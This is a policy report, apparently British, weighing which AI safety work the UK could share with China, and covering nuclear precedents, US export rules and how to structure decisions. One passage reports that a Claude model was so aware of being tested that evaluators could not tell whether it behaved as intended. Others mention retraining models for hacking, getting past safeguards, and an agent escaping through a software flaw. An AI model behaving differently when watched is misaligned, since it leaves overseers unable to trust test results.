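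*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the record of a workshop, took a more relaxed view. It described safety and performance as separate streams of research, so that companies could share their safety work and withhold the rest. That description fits tools for tracing where a picture came from, but not the "step by step" instruction, which served both safety and performance.

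### Which research could rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues examined four areas of safety research. For each, they asked whether cooperation could advance AI everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm. They ran no experiments and did not estimate the benefits of cooperating. Their reasoning, in brief:

| Area | Advances AI everywhere? | Helps the rival in particular? | Exposes secrets? | Lets a partner do harm? |
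|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Mostly unlikely | Mostly avoidable | Possibly, about chips and data centres | A hidden flaw could let a state cheat |
| Protocols | Unlikely | Very little | Avoidable | Not directly, but states may skew the rules |
| Infrastructure | Possibly, though it may add little | Possibly, but partners might notice | Depends on what it builds on | Misused computers, hidden flaws |
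| Evaluation | Only indirectly | Yes, if it reveals ways to draw out abilities | Yes for hacking, no for bias | Little from shared questions, more from joint tests |

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* concludes that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluation, but it does not advise against cooperating on the harder two.

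Verification means checking a claim that has already been made. If a developer says it trained a model on a particular dataset, verification would confirm or refute that, whereas an investigation would try to discover what data the developer had used. The checker learns little beyond whether the claim is true. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let one another fly unarmed surveillance planes over their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

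Verification still has weak points. An inspector who visits a data centre to count its chips will also see its security systems, and a partner who helps write the checking software could plant a flaw and later use it to fake compliance. The researchers suggest developing the software in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Protocols are written procedures, such as rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. They mostly set down what everyone already knows, so the UK and China would reveal little by writing them together. The main danger is political, because governments and companies have used standards bodies to favour their own industries.

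Infrastructure covers shared computers and software. A cluster of chips bought for safety experiments could also train a military model. Test software is much less sensitive, and AISI already gives away Inspect, a program for testing models. The risk of cooperating on evaluation depends on what is being tested. Two countries can compare how often a model gives false or biased answers, or whether it behaves worse in Mandarin than in English, without discussing weapons.

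This ranking is plausible, but none of the paper's 22 authors lists a Chinese employer, and they mostly had the United States and China in mind. Britain builds fewer frontier models than either, so it has less capability of its own to pass on. Its most sensitive knowledge is what AISI has learned about the weaknesses of American models. Because the researchers compared only risks, a harmless project would rank well even if it achieved nothing.

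### What have scientists agreed since?

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggested that it might be safer for Washington to avoid technical matters and discuss risk management or incident reporting instead. That would rule out much of the verification research that Bucknall and colleagues favour.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is more optimistic. It came out of a meeting in April 2025, where more than 100 people from 11 countries met to agree which problems safety researchers should work on first. A second meeting in May 2026 drew people from 13 countries. Contributors included staff from Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI.

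*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) adopts Bucknall's argument and goes further. It says that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of the results often "serves every party at little to no competitive cost". It gives the example of Boeing and Airbus, which compete to sell aircraft but share information about air safety. Its list of promising subjects for cooperation includes verification, risk management standards and some risk evaluations, although Bucknall and colleagues had found evaluation harder to share.

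The Consensus is good evidence that Chinese and Western specialists can agree on an agenda. It is weaker evidence that the agenda is safe to share, because people who work on AI safety have reason to think more such work would be useful, and no intelligence agency appears among the contributors. It is also not an independent check on the Bucknall paper, because Bucknall contributed to the Consensus and Sören Mindermann, one of its lead writers, co-wrote the paper.

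Scientists from both sides have also issued joint statements at their unofficial meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued in Venice in September 2024, stressed the need for independent audits. At the 2026 meeting in London, which an Oxford University research group co-hosted, the scientists warned that within a year people with minimal technical skill would have some of the hacking abilities of a state, Tsinghua University reported. Cyberattacks did rise that autumn, but the attackers used familiar methods.

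Two other channels involve Europeans. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue held four meetings of Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025 (Center for International Security and Strategy, *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). AIR Net (2025), a research network on AI governance, has a more direct British link because Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge chaired its launch with Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

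These meetings let specialists try out ideas before any government has to defend them, but they can't resolve the disputes between governments. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) proposed starting with cyberattacks and biological misuse, and suggested a voluntary list of unacceptable uses of AI in hacking. In the Chinese version, on the website of the Center for International Security and Strategy, Xiao called the main obstacles more political than technical and asked governments not to add sanctions or technology restrictions just before talks. Britain could agree to the list without accepting that request.

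### From phone numbers to unreleased results

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which countries agree on a goal and pursue it separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. Coordination usually reveals less. The activities below run roughly from the least revealing to the most:

| Activity | What crosses the border | Who gains | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
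| Emergency contacts | Names and numbers, then facts about an accident | Both, especially the country under apparent attack | Agree beforehand which facts callers may give |
| Shared definitions of incidents | Wording and thresholds | Both | Define incidents by their effects |
| Common reporting standards | A blank form, then completed reports | Both, and anyone running similar systems | Leave out flaws nobody has fixed |
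| Research on verifying agreements | Methods, prototypes, some knowledge of chips | Both, if they want an agreement | Work in public on ordinary hardware |
| Published evaluation methods | Test software and sample questions | Every developer, especially those with few testers | Hold back weapons questions and ways to draw out abilities |
| Joint testing of released models | Scores, and perhaps ways round safeguards | The model's developer and its users | Each side tests on its own computers |
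| Exchange of unreleased results | Abilities and weaknesses of future models | Mostly the side that is behind | Send a warning without the test |

**Emergency contacts** reveal almost nothing until somebody calls. If a British official rings Beijing about an AI agent inside an electricity company's network, the Chinese government learns that British defenders have spotted it. If Beijing sent the agent, its hackers can then change their methods. The caller should therefore give the time, the suspicious addresses and the help Britain wants, but not explain how the intrusion was detected. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. London needs the same habit with Beijing, because officials will find an unlikely explanation harder to believe from someone they have never spoken to.

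With **shared definitions**, officials would know when to call their counterparts. Washington and Beijing have agreed on an incident channel, but the White House said it was for "SI incidents" and China's State Council said "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). SI stands for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI, so the difference may be only in wording. It is harder to decide whether a model that leaves its test environment but damages nothing has caused an incident. A definition based on effects could cover any case in which an AI system reaches another organisation's computers without permission.

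**Reporting standards** set out what a report contains and who receives it. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes an American and Chinese proposal to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Sharing a blank form is harmless, but sharing completed reports may not be. Suppose a British company's AI agent escapes through a flaw in widely used cloud software. Chinese officials would need to know which network addresses it is using and how to shut it down, but the description of the flaw can wait until the software's maker has fixed it. Bucknall and colleagues note that existing databases of AI incidents rely on news reports, so even a limited exchange would add information.

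**Research on verification** could eventually make stronger promises possible, such as a limit on the computing power a developer uses to train a model. British and Chinese mathematicians could publish methods for proving how much computing power a developer used without revealing anything about the model. Projects that depend on the details of a particular chip are more sensitive, and some would need an export licence. Researchers could avoid most of this difficulty by working only with chips that anyone can buy.

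**Published evaluation methods** are available to everyone, so Britain should assume that the Chinese military will read them. The network of safety institutes that AISI belongs to agreed early in 2026 on evaluation principles such as reproducibility, but was still discussing what information to share, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). Publishing a test's questions can also make its results unreliable, because a model trained on them will score too high.

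How to test a model that is aware of being tested is a good subject for open work with China. Bengio and colleagues report that Apollo Research, a testing organisation, found this awareness so strong in one Claude model that its tests could not reliably show whether the model was behaving as its developers intended. Chinese researchers have found the same problem in other models. Both governments need to know whether they can trust test results, and studying the reliability of tests in general reveals little about any weapon.

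**Joint testing of released models** could begin with a Chinese open-weight model that AISI can already download. British and Chinese testers would each run the same harmless questions in English and Mandarin, then compare scores. They would learn more by retraining the model for hacking to see how dangerous a criminal could make it. They might then share the result but not the retraining method, which would be close to instructions for misuse. Even American companies find this kind of arrangement difficult. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models earlier in 2026.

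**Unreleased results** would show China what a future model can do and where its safeguards fail, in time to exploit both. Britain should not exchange such results routinely, because companies gave AISI access in confidence. It might make an exception for an immediate danger. For example, it could warn Beijing that a new technique lets amateurs get past the biological safeguards on several companies' models, but not describe the technique. Bucknall and colleagues mention early versions of secure test environments that keep the test data private. In principle, one country could use such a system to run secret questions on another's secret model, and both would see only the score. Neither should rely on it for dangerous models until outsiders have tried hard to break it.

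*UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China* (Lin, 2026) reports that Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, proposed "crisis hotlines and incident reporting, testing and evaluation" in Doha. These proposals cover nearly everything in the table. Officials could offer the hotline and the reporting form almost at once, but they would need to decide what "testing" included before agreeing to it.

### Is nuclear cooperation a good guide?

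Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The Americans gained too, because an unauthorised Soviet explosion could have started a war. Bucknall and colleagues note that early versions of the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about weapons.

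Ding's *Keep your enemies safer* found that countries have not always helped one another with safety, and argued that the technology itself is part of the reason. As *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises his argument, sharing complex safety devices takes close technical work and a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing secrets. By that reasoning, the UK and China should find it easy to set up an emergency line or agree on what counts as an incident, but very hard to test an unreleased model together.

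A later programme between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories is closer to what joint AI testing might involve. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) traces it to a request by a State Department official in July 1994. Scientists worked on subjects such as verifying arms control treaties. The programme ended after a committee of the House of Representatives, led by Christopher Cox, alleged in 1999 that the exchanges had helped China obtain American nuclear secrets.

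The public evidence does not settle whether the committee was right. George Tenet, then director of central intelligence, reported in April 1999 that China had obtained classified information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its weapons programme. His finding did not establish that China had obtained the secrets through the exchanges. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* replied that elaborate controls had governed the scientists' contacts from the start, and that the work was only beginning to produce results. The FBI's espionage case against Wen Ho Lee, a former Los Alamos physicist, later collapsed.

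Contact resumed slowly. In 2014 the physicist Hui Zhang proposed restarting the exchanges with "less sensitive activities", according to Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014). Two years later the US and China opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing. NTI (2026), a non-profit group that works on nuclear risks, reported that rivalry has since derailed official work on nuclear security, but that experts from both countries still met unofficially at the centre in July 2026.

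The nuclear cases support sharing simple measures first and show that suspicion can end a programme even if nobody proves a leak. But a permissive action link did not make a Soviet warhead more powerful, whereas training an AI model to follow instructions changes the model itself. Governments own nuclear weapons and can order their armed forces to fit locks, but private companies build most frontier AI, so a promise from Beijing is useful only if Chinese companies keep it.

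China is also a stronger partner in AI than it was in nuclear cooperation. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes China as "a latecomer in all and eager to learn" when that cooperation began. In AI, China makes the best open-weight models and has skilled safety researchers. A British safety method would therefore often add less to what China already has, and Britain could learn more in return.

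### Would contact help Chinese intelligence?

Even a meeting about harmless subjects can help a spy. A visiting scientist may find out who at AISI tests which company's models, who is unhappy with their salary, and who would accept an invitation to lecture in Shanghai. MI5 has warned about the paid recruitment of academics, which could begin this way. Bucknall and colleagues consider hidden software flaws and misused computers, but not recruitment. A ranking based on technical content therefore understates the danger of projects that bring the same people together for months.

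Supporters of contact reply that both sides learn from it. In an article for the American Foreign Service Association, Pan argues that steady scientific diplomacy on nuclear matters has benefited the United States as well as China. *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026* praises the "quiet channels through which we listen to and engage our adversaries". But an intelligence chief would value such channels partly for what they tell her own service. Chinese officials will know this, and may suspect that a British offer to discuss AI accidents is a way to study Chinese laboratories. Beijing would be more likely to believe the offer if it came from a diplomat or the head of AISI.

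Ending official talks would also leave most existing contact in place. British and Chinese computer scientists already write papers together, often without their universities knowing. A dozen officials whom MI5 has briefed and who report any odd question or generous invitation are probably harder to exploit than an academic who thinks of a Chinese co-author only as a friend.

These replies are convincing for hotlines, definitions and reporting standards, which need few people and no visits to laboratories. They are much less convincing for a shared research centre or long staff exchanges, where a recruiter would have months to win someone's trust. If Britain tries joint testing, each country's testers could stay in their own country and exchange agreed files through a small office, which would keep a record of everything it sent. If someone later claimed that the project had leaked secrets,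 ministers could check the record.

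## How far do ties with the United States limit the UK's choices?

The United States can make almost any British decision about China harder, but it can block only some of them. It controls exports of the most advanced AI chips, and American companies decide whether AISI may test most unreleased frontier models. British ministers still decide which students to admit, what research to fund and whether to talk to the Chinese government.

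### How do American export rules reach Britain?

American export law still applies to American technology after it leaves the United States. A British company that sells an American AI chip to another British company may need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department. The law can also cover goods with no American parts if a foreign factory made them with American software or equipment. The United States restricted Huawei's chips in this way in 2020.

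In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The bureau said it wanted to stop them from avoiding existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China.

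The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip power. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach it. Suppose a data centre in Wales bought 2,000 H100s to serve British hospitals, and a year later wanted to rent half of them to the London office of a Chinese car maker. The rule covers such changes of use, so the operator would probably need an American licence even though everyone involved was in Britain. Building the chips into a British server would not avoid the rule, because the bureau has dropped its usual exemption for foreign products that contain only a little American technology. Data centres that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

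The new rule should not affect most university research, because it concerns companies. A Chinese doctoral student who trains a small model on her department's computers should not trigger it, but a British supercomputer centre that gave Alibaba a large share of its capacity for a joint project might need a licence.

### What else does Britain rely on?

Chatham House considers the UK far more dependent on the United States than on China, both economically and technologically. A British laboratory that owns American chips can keep using them after a political quarrel, but an American cloud company can end its contract, and an American developer can cut off access to a closed model within minutes. A British scientist can avoid American developers by downloading a Chinese model, but she will probably still run it on American chips.

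Companies can also withdraw from UK AI projects for reasons unrelated to China. In October 2026 Microsoft reportedly ended its contract for an AI supercomputer that the company Nscale planned to build in Loughton, Essex. Delays in connecting the site to the electricity grid had threatened the project, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* (2026).

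*UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the British and American defence ministries announced a partnership on AI and autonomous systems in September 2026. The ministries want systems that can work together across sea lanes and airspace. If the Pentagon refuses to connect to software with Chinese components, British forces will have a strong reason to avoid those components too.

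Britain and the United States have shared intercepted communications since the 1940s, in an alliance that also includes Canada, Australia and New Zealand. By convention, a country that receives intelligence needs the supplier's consent to pass it on. If an American agency found a Chinese AI agent inside a British electricity network, the UK might need US permission before giving China the details. British officials could still share anything their own defenders had found.

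Washington might also share less intelligence with a government it thought was too close to China. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, warned MPs in its *Comments to the UK Parliament Foreign Affairs Committee* that deep engagement with China would probably damage trust with the United States, Australia, Japan and the EU. The warning is plausible, but ITIF gave no example of an ally that had lost access to intelligence in this way.

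### What did the 2025 agreements commit Britain to?

Britain and the United States made two agreements in 2025 that bear on China. Neither is legally binding.

| | Economic Prosperity Deal, May 2025 | Technology Prosperity Deal, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Tariffs and trade | AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology |
| Security terms | Cooperation on export controls, investment screening and the security of technology suppliers | Joint analysis of threats to research, and encouraging allies to adopt similar protections |
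| Position in late 2026 | Partly implemented | Suspended in December 2025, partly revived since February 2026 |

The strongest security terms in the US-UK trade agreement concern steel and aluminium. According to the White House's *General Terms for the United States of America and the United Kingdom* (2025), Britain would get lower tariffs in return for meeting American requirements on supply chain security and factory ownership. Relief from future tariffs in other industries also depends on secure supply chains. The agreement does not name China or require Britain to copy any American restriction, but Washington could use this condition to ask a British manufacturer of robots or computer equipment to remove Chinese parts before it granted a lower tariff.

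Britain has received some of the promised benefits. By July 2026 the United States had cut tariffs on British cars and aircraft parts but had set no date for the promised steel quota, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-UK Trade Relations* (2026). Despite the agreement, President Trump announced a 10% tariff on many British goods that month, on the grounds that the UK only partly blocks imports made with forced labour.

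The technology agreement is more directly about AI. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, the two governments plan joint research programmes involving UKRI and the US National Science Foundation. The foundation's proposed limits on work with China could therefore affect more British scientists.

The memorandum takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on the trade agreement, so Washington could easily suspend it. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said in December 2025 that work would resume when Britain had made enough progress in the trade talks. American officials were frustrated by British rules on food and industrial goods, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025).

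Some work reportedly resumed in February 2026. But Kirkwood (2026) reports in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that by late October the two sides still disagreed about Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules. She also reports that companies had abandoned some of the investments linked to the agreement, which originally totalled £31 billion. None of these disputes was about China, so a British government that cut its ties with Chinese laboratories to please Washington could still lose the technology agreement over another issue, such as food standards.

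### Could talks with China cost AISI its access?

AISI can test unreleased models because their developers, most of them American, choose to let it. A company that feared a leak to China could delay AISI's access, withhold the version without safeguards, or work only with AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. British ministers would then know less about the models most likely to affect the country.

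No company or American official appears to have made this threat in public, and some evidence suggests that the talks with China did not greatly worry Washington. Four months after the first UK–China talks on AI, held in Beijing, Trump signed the technology agreement, which promised that AISI and the American centre would work more closely, exchange staff and study what the most advanced models can do. The United States would probably not have promised this if the Beijing talks had been a serious concern.

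American companies also accept some contact with Chinese specialists, since their staff helped to write the Singapore Consensus. Even ITIF, which wants Britain to join American export controls on AI, told MPs that joint efforts to address global AI risks "should be encouraged". The United States now has its own channel with Beijing for AI incidents, so it could hardly object on principle to a British one.

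But all of this contact involved talks or published research. The Beijing meeting produced no joint tests, so it gave American companies little to worry about. They might react very differently if AISI began testing models with a Chinese institute whose staff had links to the Ministry of State Security. AISI learns how to get past the safeguards on American models, and an engineer can reveal such a method in conversation.

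American export law may be less of an obstacle than the developers' own terms. The November rule formally removed the Biden administration's January 2025 control on the trained parameters of certain AI models, but AISI's promises of confidentiality to developers still apply. If AISI told developers in advance what it planned to discuss with China, they could object to a particular subject before they lost confidence in the institute as a whole.

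### Match Washington or build other ties?

ITIF says Britain should join the United States in restricting exports of AI, chips and other advanced technology to China. It describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by trading with China while the others hold back, but all end up worse off if everyone trades. Beijing can exploit this by offering benefits to one ally at a time. Common rules would stop a Chinese company from buying a technology in Britain after failing to get it in the United States.

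This argument is stronger for an unusual chip design than for published AI methods, judged by the test of marginal contribution. American policy also changes too often to be easy to copy. The Biden administration announced a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025, and four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials judge applications to export certain chips. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps another rule on hold until 10 January 2027. That rule would extend restrictions to companies affiliated with those already on American lists. If Britain had copied each measure when it appeared, it would have had to keep rewriting its own law.

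Chatham House gives nearly the opposite advice, arguing that general alignment with Washington against China would harm British interests and that some engagement with Chinese technology is unavoidable even if the United States retaliates. For major investments in the 17 sensitive sectors of the National Security and Investment Act, which include AI, it recommends favouring British companies first, then companies from allies other than the United States. It would keep Chinese language models out of important systems and be just as careful about American ones, because whoever builds a model has a lot of influence over what its users read.

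Chatham House is right that an American supplier can put pressure on Britain too, but British and allied companies cannot yet replace American chips or the best American models. The think tank acknowledges that developing AI with European and Asian partners is more realistic than doing it alone. A hospital that refused both American and Chinese models today would probably have to use a worse one. Chatham House's advice makes more sense as a plan for the next decade, starting with systems that would be hard to replace later.

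Andrew Small of the European Council on Foreign Relations told the Business and Trade Committee in May 2026 that Britain should form separate "clubs" of countries for the sectors it cares about most. Only some would include the United States. Members would coordinate their subsidies, government purchases and security rules so that companies outside China had a large enough market to survive. Small said that when France changed its subsidies for electric cars, the Chinese share of the market fell from about 30% to 4% within months. He also thought common cyber security rules could keep Chinese products out of markets for connected devices, which would include many robots and vehicles that use AI.

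Sam Olsen of the intelligence company Sibylline told the same hearing that a group of middle powers could push back against China, and gave copper as an example. China refines about half the world's supply, while the NATO countries, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand together refine about 19%, which he thought was enough to give them some influence. But his figure includes the United States, a NATO member, so it does not show what the others could do without it. They would have even less influence over AI chips, because they all depend on American designs.

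Grzegorz Stec of the Mercator Institute for China Studies warned that a coalition also needs the will to act. He said many EU countries had given themselves powers to block foreign investments but did not use them against China, and that Beijing believed European societies would not put up with the economic pain of a dispute.

Britain already belongs to Pax Silica, a US-led coalition that the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and AI equipment. It has 24 signatories, including Japan, India, Germany and the EU, according to Britain News' *US State Department to pilot AI supply chain platform in Panama*. Britain has also looked to Europe. In June 2026 Peter Kyle, then business secretary, suggested a technology partnership with the EU like the one Britain has with the United States (Martuscelli, 2026, *UK business secretary moots tech deal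 with EU*).

The UK's agreement with Germany goes further on AI safety. In 2026 the two governments promised to work more closely on research, testing and international standards for advanced AI, according to Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security*. Germany plans to set up a national AI safety body, which could learn from AISI.

A German institute would also need American companies' permission to test their unreleased models, so the agreement does not end Britain's dependence on them. But the two countries can test Chinese open-weight models without permission. They could also divide the work, with one studying cyberattacks and the other the reliability of medical software. If both got the same worrying result from an American model, its developer would find the result harder to dismiss.

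### Does Britain have any room of its own?

Britain followed the United States in banning Huawei from 5G, but only after Washington went beyond complaints and restricted the company's access to chips. Chatham House says the ban left Britain without the most advanced 5G networks, but does not estimate how much of the country's lag the ban caused.

Britain has so far resisted US pressure to drop its digital services tax, which takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces earn from British users. Washington wants to protect these companies, most of which are American. Britain kept the tax when it signed the 2025 trade agreement. In April 2026 Trump said he would "probably put a big tariff on the UK" if it did not drop the tax, the Congressional Research Service reports. Two months later he threatened a 100% tariff on any European country that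 introduced such a tax.

The UK's digital services tax was still in place in late October, but British resistance may be weakening. In August the government said it was willing to discuss the tax, after the Trump administration insisted that its tariff threat was "not a bluff" (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*).

The two cases suggest that Britain has the most freedom where it can carry out a decision without American help, although the tax is only a partial guide because it has nothing to do with China. Washington could punish Britain for the tax but could not stop it from collecting the money. With Huawei, Washington could change the equipment itself. A crisis hotline to Beijing is more like the tax, because British officials can use it without an American licence. Renting a thousand advanced chips to a Chinese company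 is more like the Huawei case. Joint testing with China falls in between, since AISI can download Chinese models freely but needs American companies for much of its other work.

Fear of US punishment can also change British policy before Washington acts. Days before Burnham became prime minister, British diplomats assured Trump officials that he would not target American technology companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). If ministers have dropped a plan to work with China on AI for similar reasons, the public may never hear of it.

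## How can one policy weigh all three aims?

A single policy could ban a few partners and purposes, approve low-risk work in advance, and give experts a deadline for deciding the rest. MPs, officials and think tanks have each proposed parts of this. They disagree mainly about how much the government should settle before anyone applies. A university can get a quick answer from a published list, but that answer may not suit its project. Deciding each case separately can take account of the details, but it is slower and less predictable.

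### What did the MPs propose?

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded on 2 November 2026 that the government had "no operational China framework". Ministers had chosen priorities but had not turned them into rules that a company or an official could apply. *Government has failed to deliver on China promises, says BIST Committee* (2026), the committee's news release, gives the example of Ming Yang, a Chinese wind turbine maker. After years of negotiations over a £1.5 billion factory in Britain, ministers blocked the investment at the last moment, citing unspecified national security concerns. Turbines have little to do with AI, but a laboratory also can't tell whether ministers would refuse its project if they don't explain why they refused earlier ones.

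The committee wants every level of government to make decisions by the same method, combining an assessment of the threat with an estimate of costs and benefits. The committee would also sort trade and investment into red, amber and green zones. The red zone would be closed to China and would contain a small number of capabilities that Britain must keep for itself or develop with allies. Amber activities could go ahead if the parties took steps to reduce the risk, and green ones could go ahead freely. Outside the red zone, the government would help British companies in chosen sectors by negotiating access to Chinese markets, increasing export finance and improving its guidance.

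These zones cover trade and investment. The committee dealt with research separately, and its main advice was to give the slow research security system more resources. Times Higher Education reported that the MPs thought a better-resourced system would let universities form lucrative links with China without compromising national security. If they are right, those resources would serve two of the three aims.

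Some of the committee's other recommendations would affect AI. It wants tighter regulation of the data that connected vehicles in Britain exchange with foreign organisations, and a ban on high-risk connected technology in critical national infrastructure. It also wants stronger powers to keep reviewing who owns strategic British assets. Continuous review could help with university start-ups, because a company with a harmless owner today may have a different one in three years. To keep these measures consistent, the government would publish its objectives for China, make clear which minister is responsible for what, and set up one structure to coordinate the work.

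Ministers would have to adapt the zones before a university could use them for AI research. Software that coordinates ten robots might belong in the green zone when a warehouse uses it, but in the red zone when a Chinese defence institute wants to put it on armed boats. A useful definition of each zone would therefore have to cover the partner, the purpose and the access on offer, as well as the subject.

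Chinese scholars criticised the report. Li Guanjie, a researcher in Shanghai, told the state newspaper Global Times that it called for tougher restrictions while accepting that Britain needed to keep its ties with China, and did not explain how to reconcile the two (Ma and Zhang, 2026, *UK parliamentary committee seeks China trade curbs, tariff preparations*). The zones reconcile them in principle, since Britain can restrict a few activities and continue with the rest, but it is hard to decide which zone each activity belongs in.

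Ministers have until 2 January 2027 to reply to the committee, and they don't have to accept any of its recommendations. Its chair, Liam Byrne, was still arguing on 23 November that the government needed to define the limits of its policy in each field and should not respond to risk by avoiding cooperation, according to Caixin.

### Why do officials prefer to decide case by case?

During the inquiry, officials had instead defended judging each case separately. Kate Joseph, the trade department's director general for economic security, gave evidence on 30 June 2026 to the Business and Trade Committee, as it was then called. She said it did not necessarily make sense to make "relatively sweeping sector-by-sector judgments" about what was safe, because the benefits and risks differ from case to case. She said officials do share intelligence and methods of analysis, but a framework can be very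 rigid and could lead them to decisions they would not otherwise reach.

The merger of the mobile phone companies Vodafone and Three illustrates her point. Sir Chris Bryant, who appeared as trade minister and had handled the merger as telecoms minister, said part of Three's ownership had raised concerns because Vodafone held contracts with the Ministry of Defence. Ministers secured commitments to invest £11 billion and added measures to protect national security. A flat ban on companies with such owners would have prevented a merger that ministers thought they could make safe.

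Bryant also doubted that a traffic-light system was achievable. He said that businesses might rely on advice that was six months old and no longer correct, and that the government would not always want to publicise the areas that worried it most.

Both problems are real, but the government already accepts them in other policies. It publishes the 17 sensitive areas in which buyers must report takeovers, and it has published 36 categories of critical inputs, such as materials and parts, to show businesses which supplies it worries about. When Byrne compared this to the Foreign Office's travel advice, Bryant agreed that the pillars of such a system were in place. Travel advice also goes out of date, but the Foreign Office revises it, and travellers still find it more useful than none. Ministers can also make a zone public without revealing everything. For instance, they could ban joint research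 with Chinese defence institutes without saying which missing component they think those institutes need most.

A bigger weakness of deciding case by case is delay. Bryant said that on a difficult trade decision, officials advise a minister, who seeks the agreement of every other department. If they disagree, a Cabinet committee may consider it, and the prime minister settles it if necessary. That process can work for a merger worth billions, but it is too slow for a doctoral student who needs an answer before term starts. Joseph said officials would never let a proposal through for lack of time, and that they were getting faster with practice. Bryant was more critical, saying the government had taken "far too long" over some decisions and that its processes had become "much sludgier" over 15 years.

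Byrne complained that the present approach passes risk from the government to businesses. A company that doesn't know how officials weigh security against growth may abandon a deal that officials would have allowed. Lewis Neal, the British trade commissioner for China, replied that the vast majority of the companies he met understood their legal duties and risks well. However, companies that already trade in China are likely to have good lawyers, while small start-ups and lecturers with contacts in Beijing usually don't and may need the published guidance more.

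The MPs and the officials disagree less than they seemed to in the hearing, because projects in the amber zone would still need case-by-case decisions. They disagree about whether to publish rules for the clearest cases, and there is a strong argument for publishing them. Settling those cases by rule would also give the few scientific experts more time for the difficult ones.

### Could ministers choose by field, or ban all joint AI work?

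Selection by field is simpler. The Joint Commission already does this by directing official research support to four fields that don't include AI. Researchers and funders can tell quickly whether a proposal fits, but they can also relabel a proposal to make it fit, for example by presenting software that tracks people as research on heat in cities.

Deciding by field also fails to separate benefits from risks. The China-Britain Business Council, which represents companies that trade with China, told MPs that Chinese technology leads the world in renewable energy, batteries and robotics, and that Britain would need to work with China to build competitive companies in these industries (CBBC, 2026). The council has an interest in more trade, but its list is plausible. However, robotics also includes drone coordination, so ministers would let through some of the riskiest work if they approved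 the whole field and lose some of the most useful if they excluded it.

The case for firm limits usually concerns something narrower than a ban on all joint AI research, though a total ban would be clearer still. In *Putting trade and investment with China into perspective*, Parton (2025) wrote that trade and investment with China should continue, but that Britain should put national security first and set "red lines" in the economic relationship. He thought that staying firm on them would not cripple the relationship or the British economy. That argument works best when the red lines are few and narrow. AI is now a tool in most sciences, so a ban on all joint AI work would cover cancer researchers who use it to read scans. It would also stop joint work on AI safety unless ministers made an exception, and a determined engineer could evade it by calling the same mathematics "control theory".

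Red lines make more sense for particular institutions than for AI as a whole. *One Network, Two Systems*, a UK-China Transparency report on cyber security research, criticises British safeguards for examining individuals more than institutions. It notes that the United States, Canada, Taiwan, the EU and several European universities have adopted categorical restrictions. According to the report, nearly half of Britain's cyber partnerships with China have begun since 2020. Many of the staff at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications who took part in one collaboration were also doing defence research.

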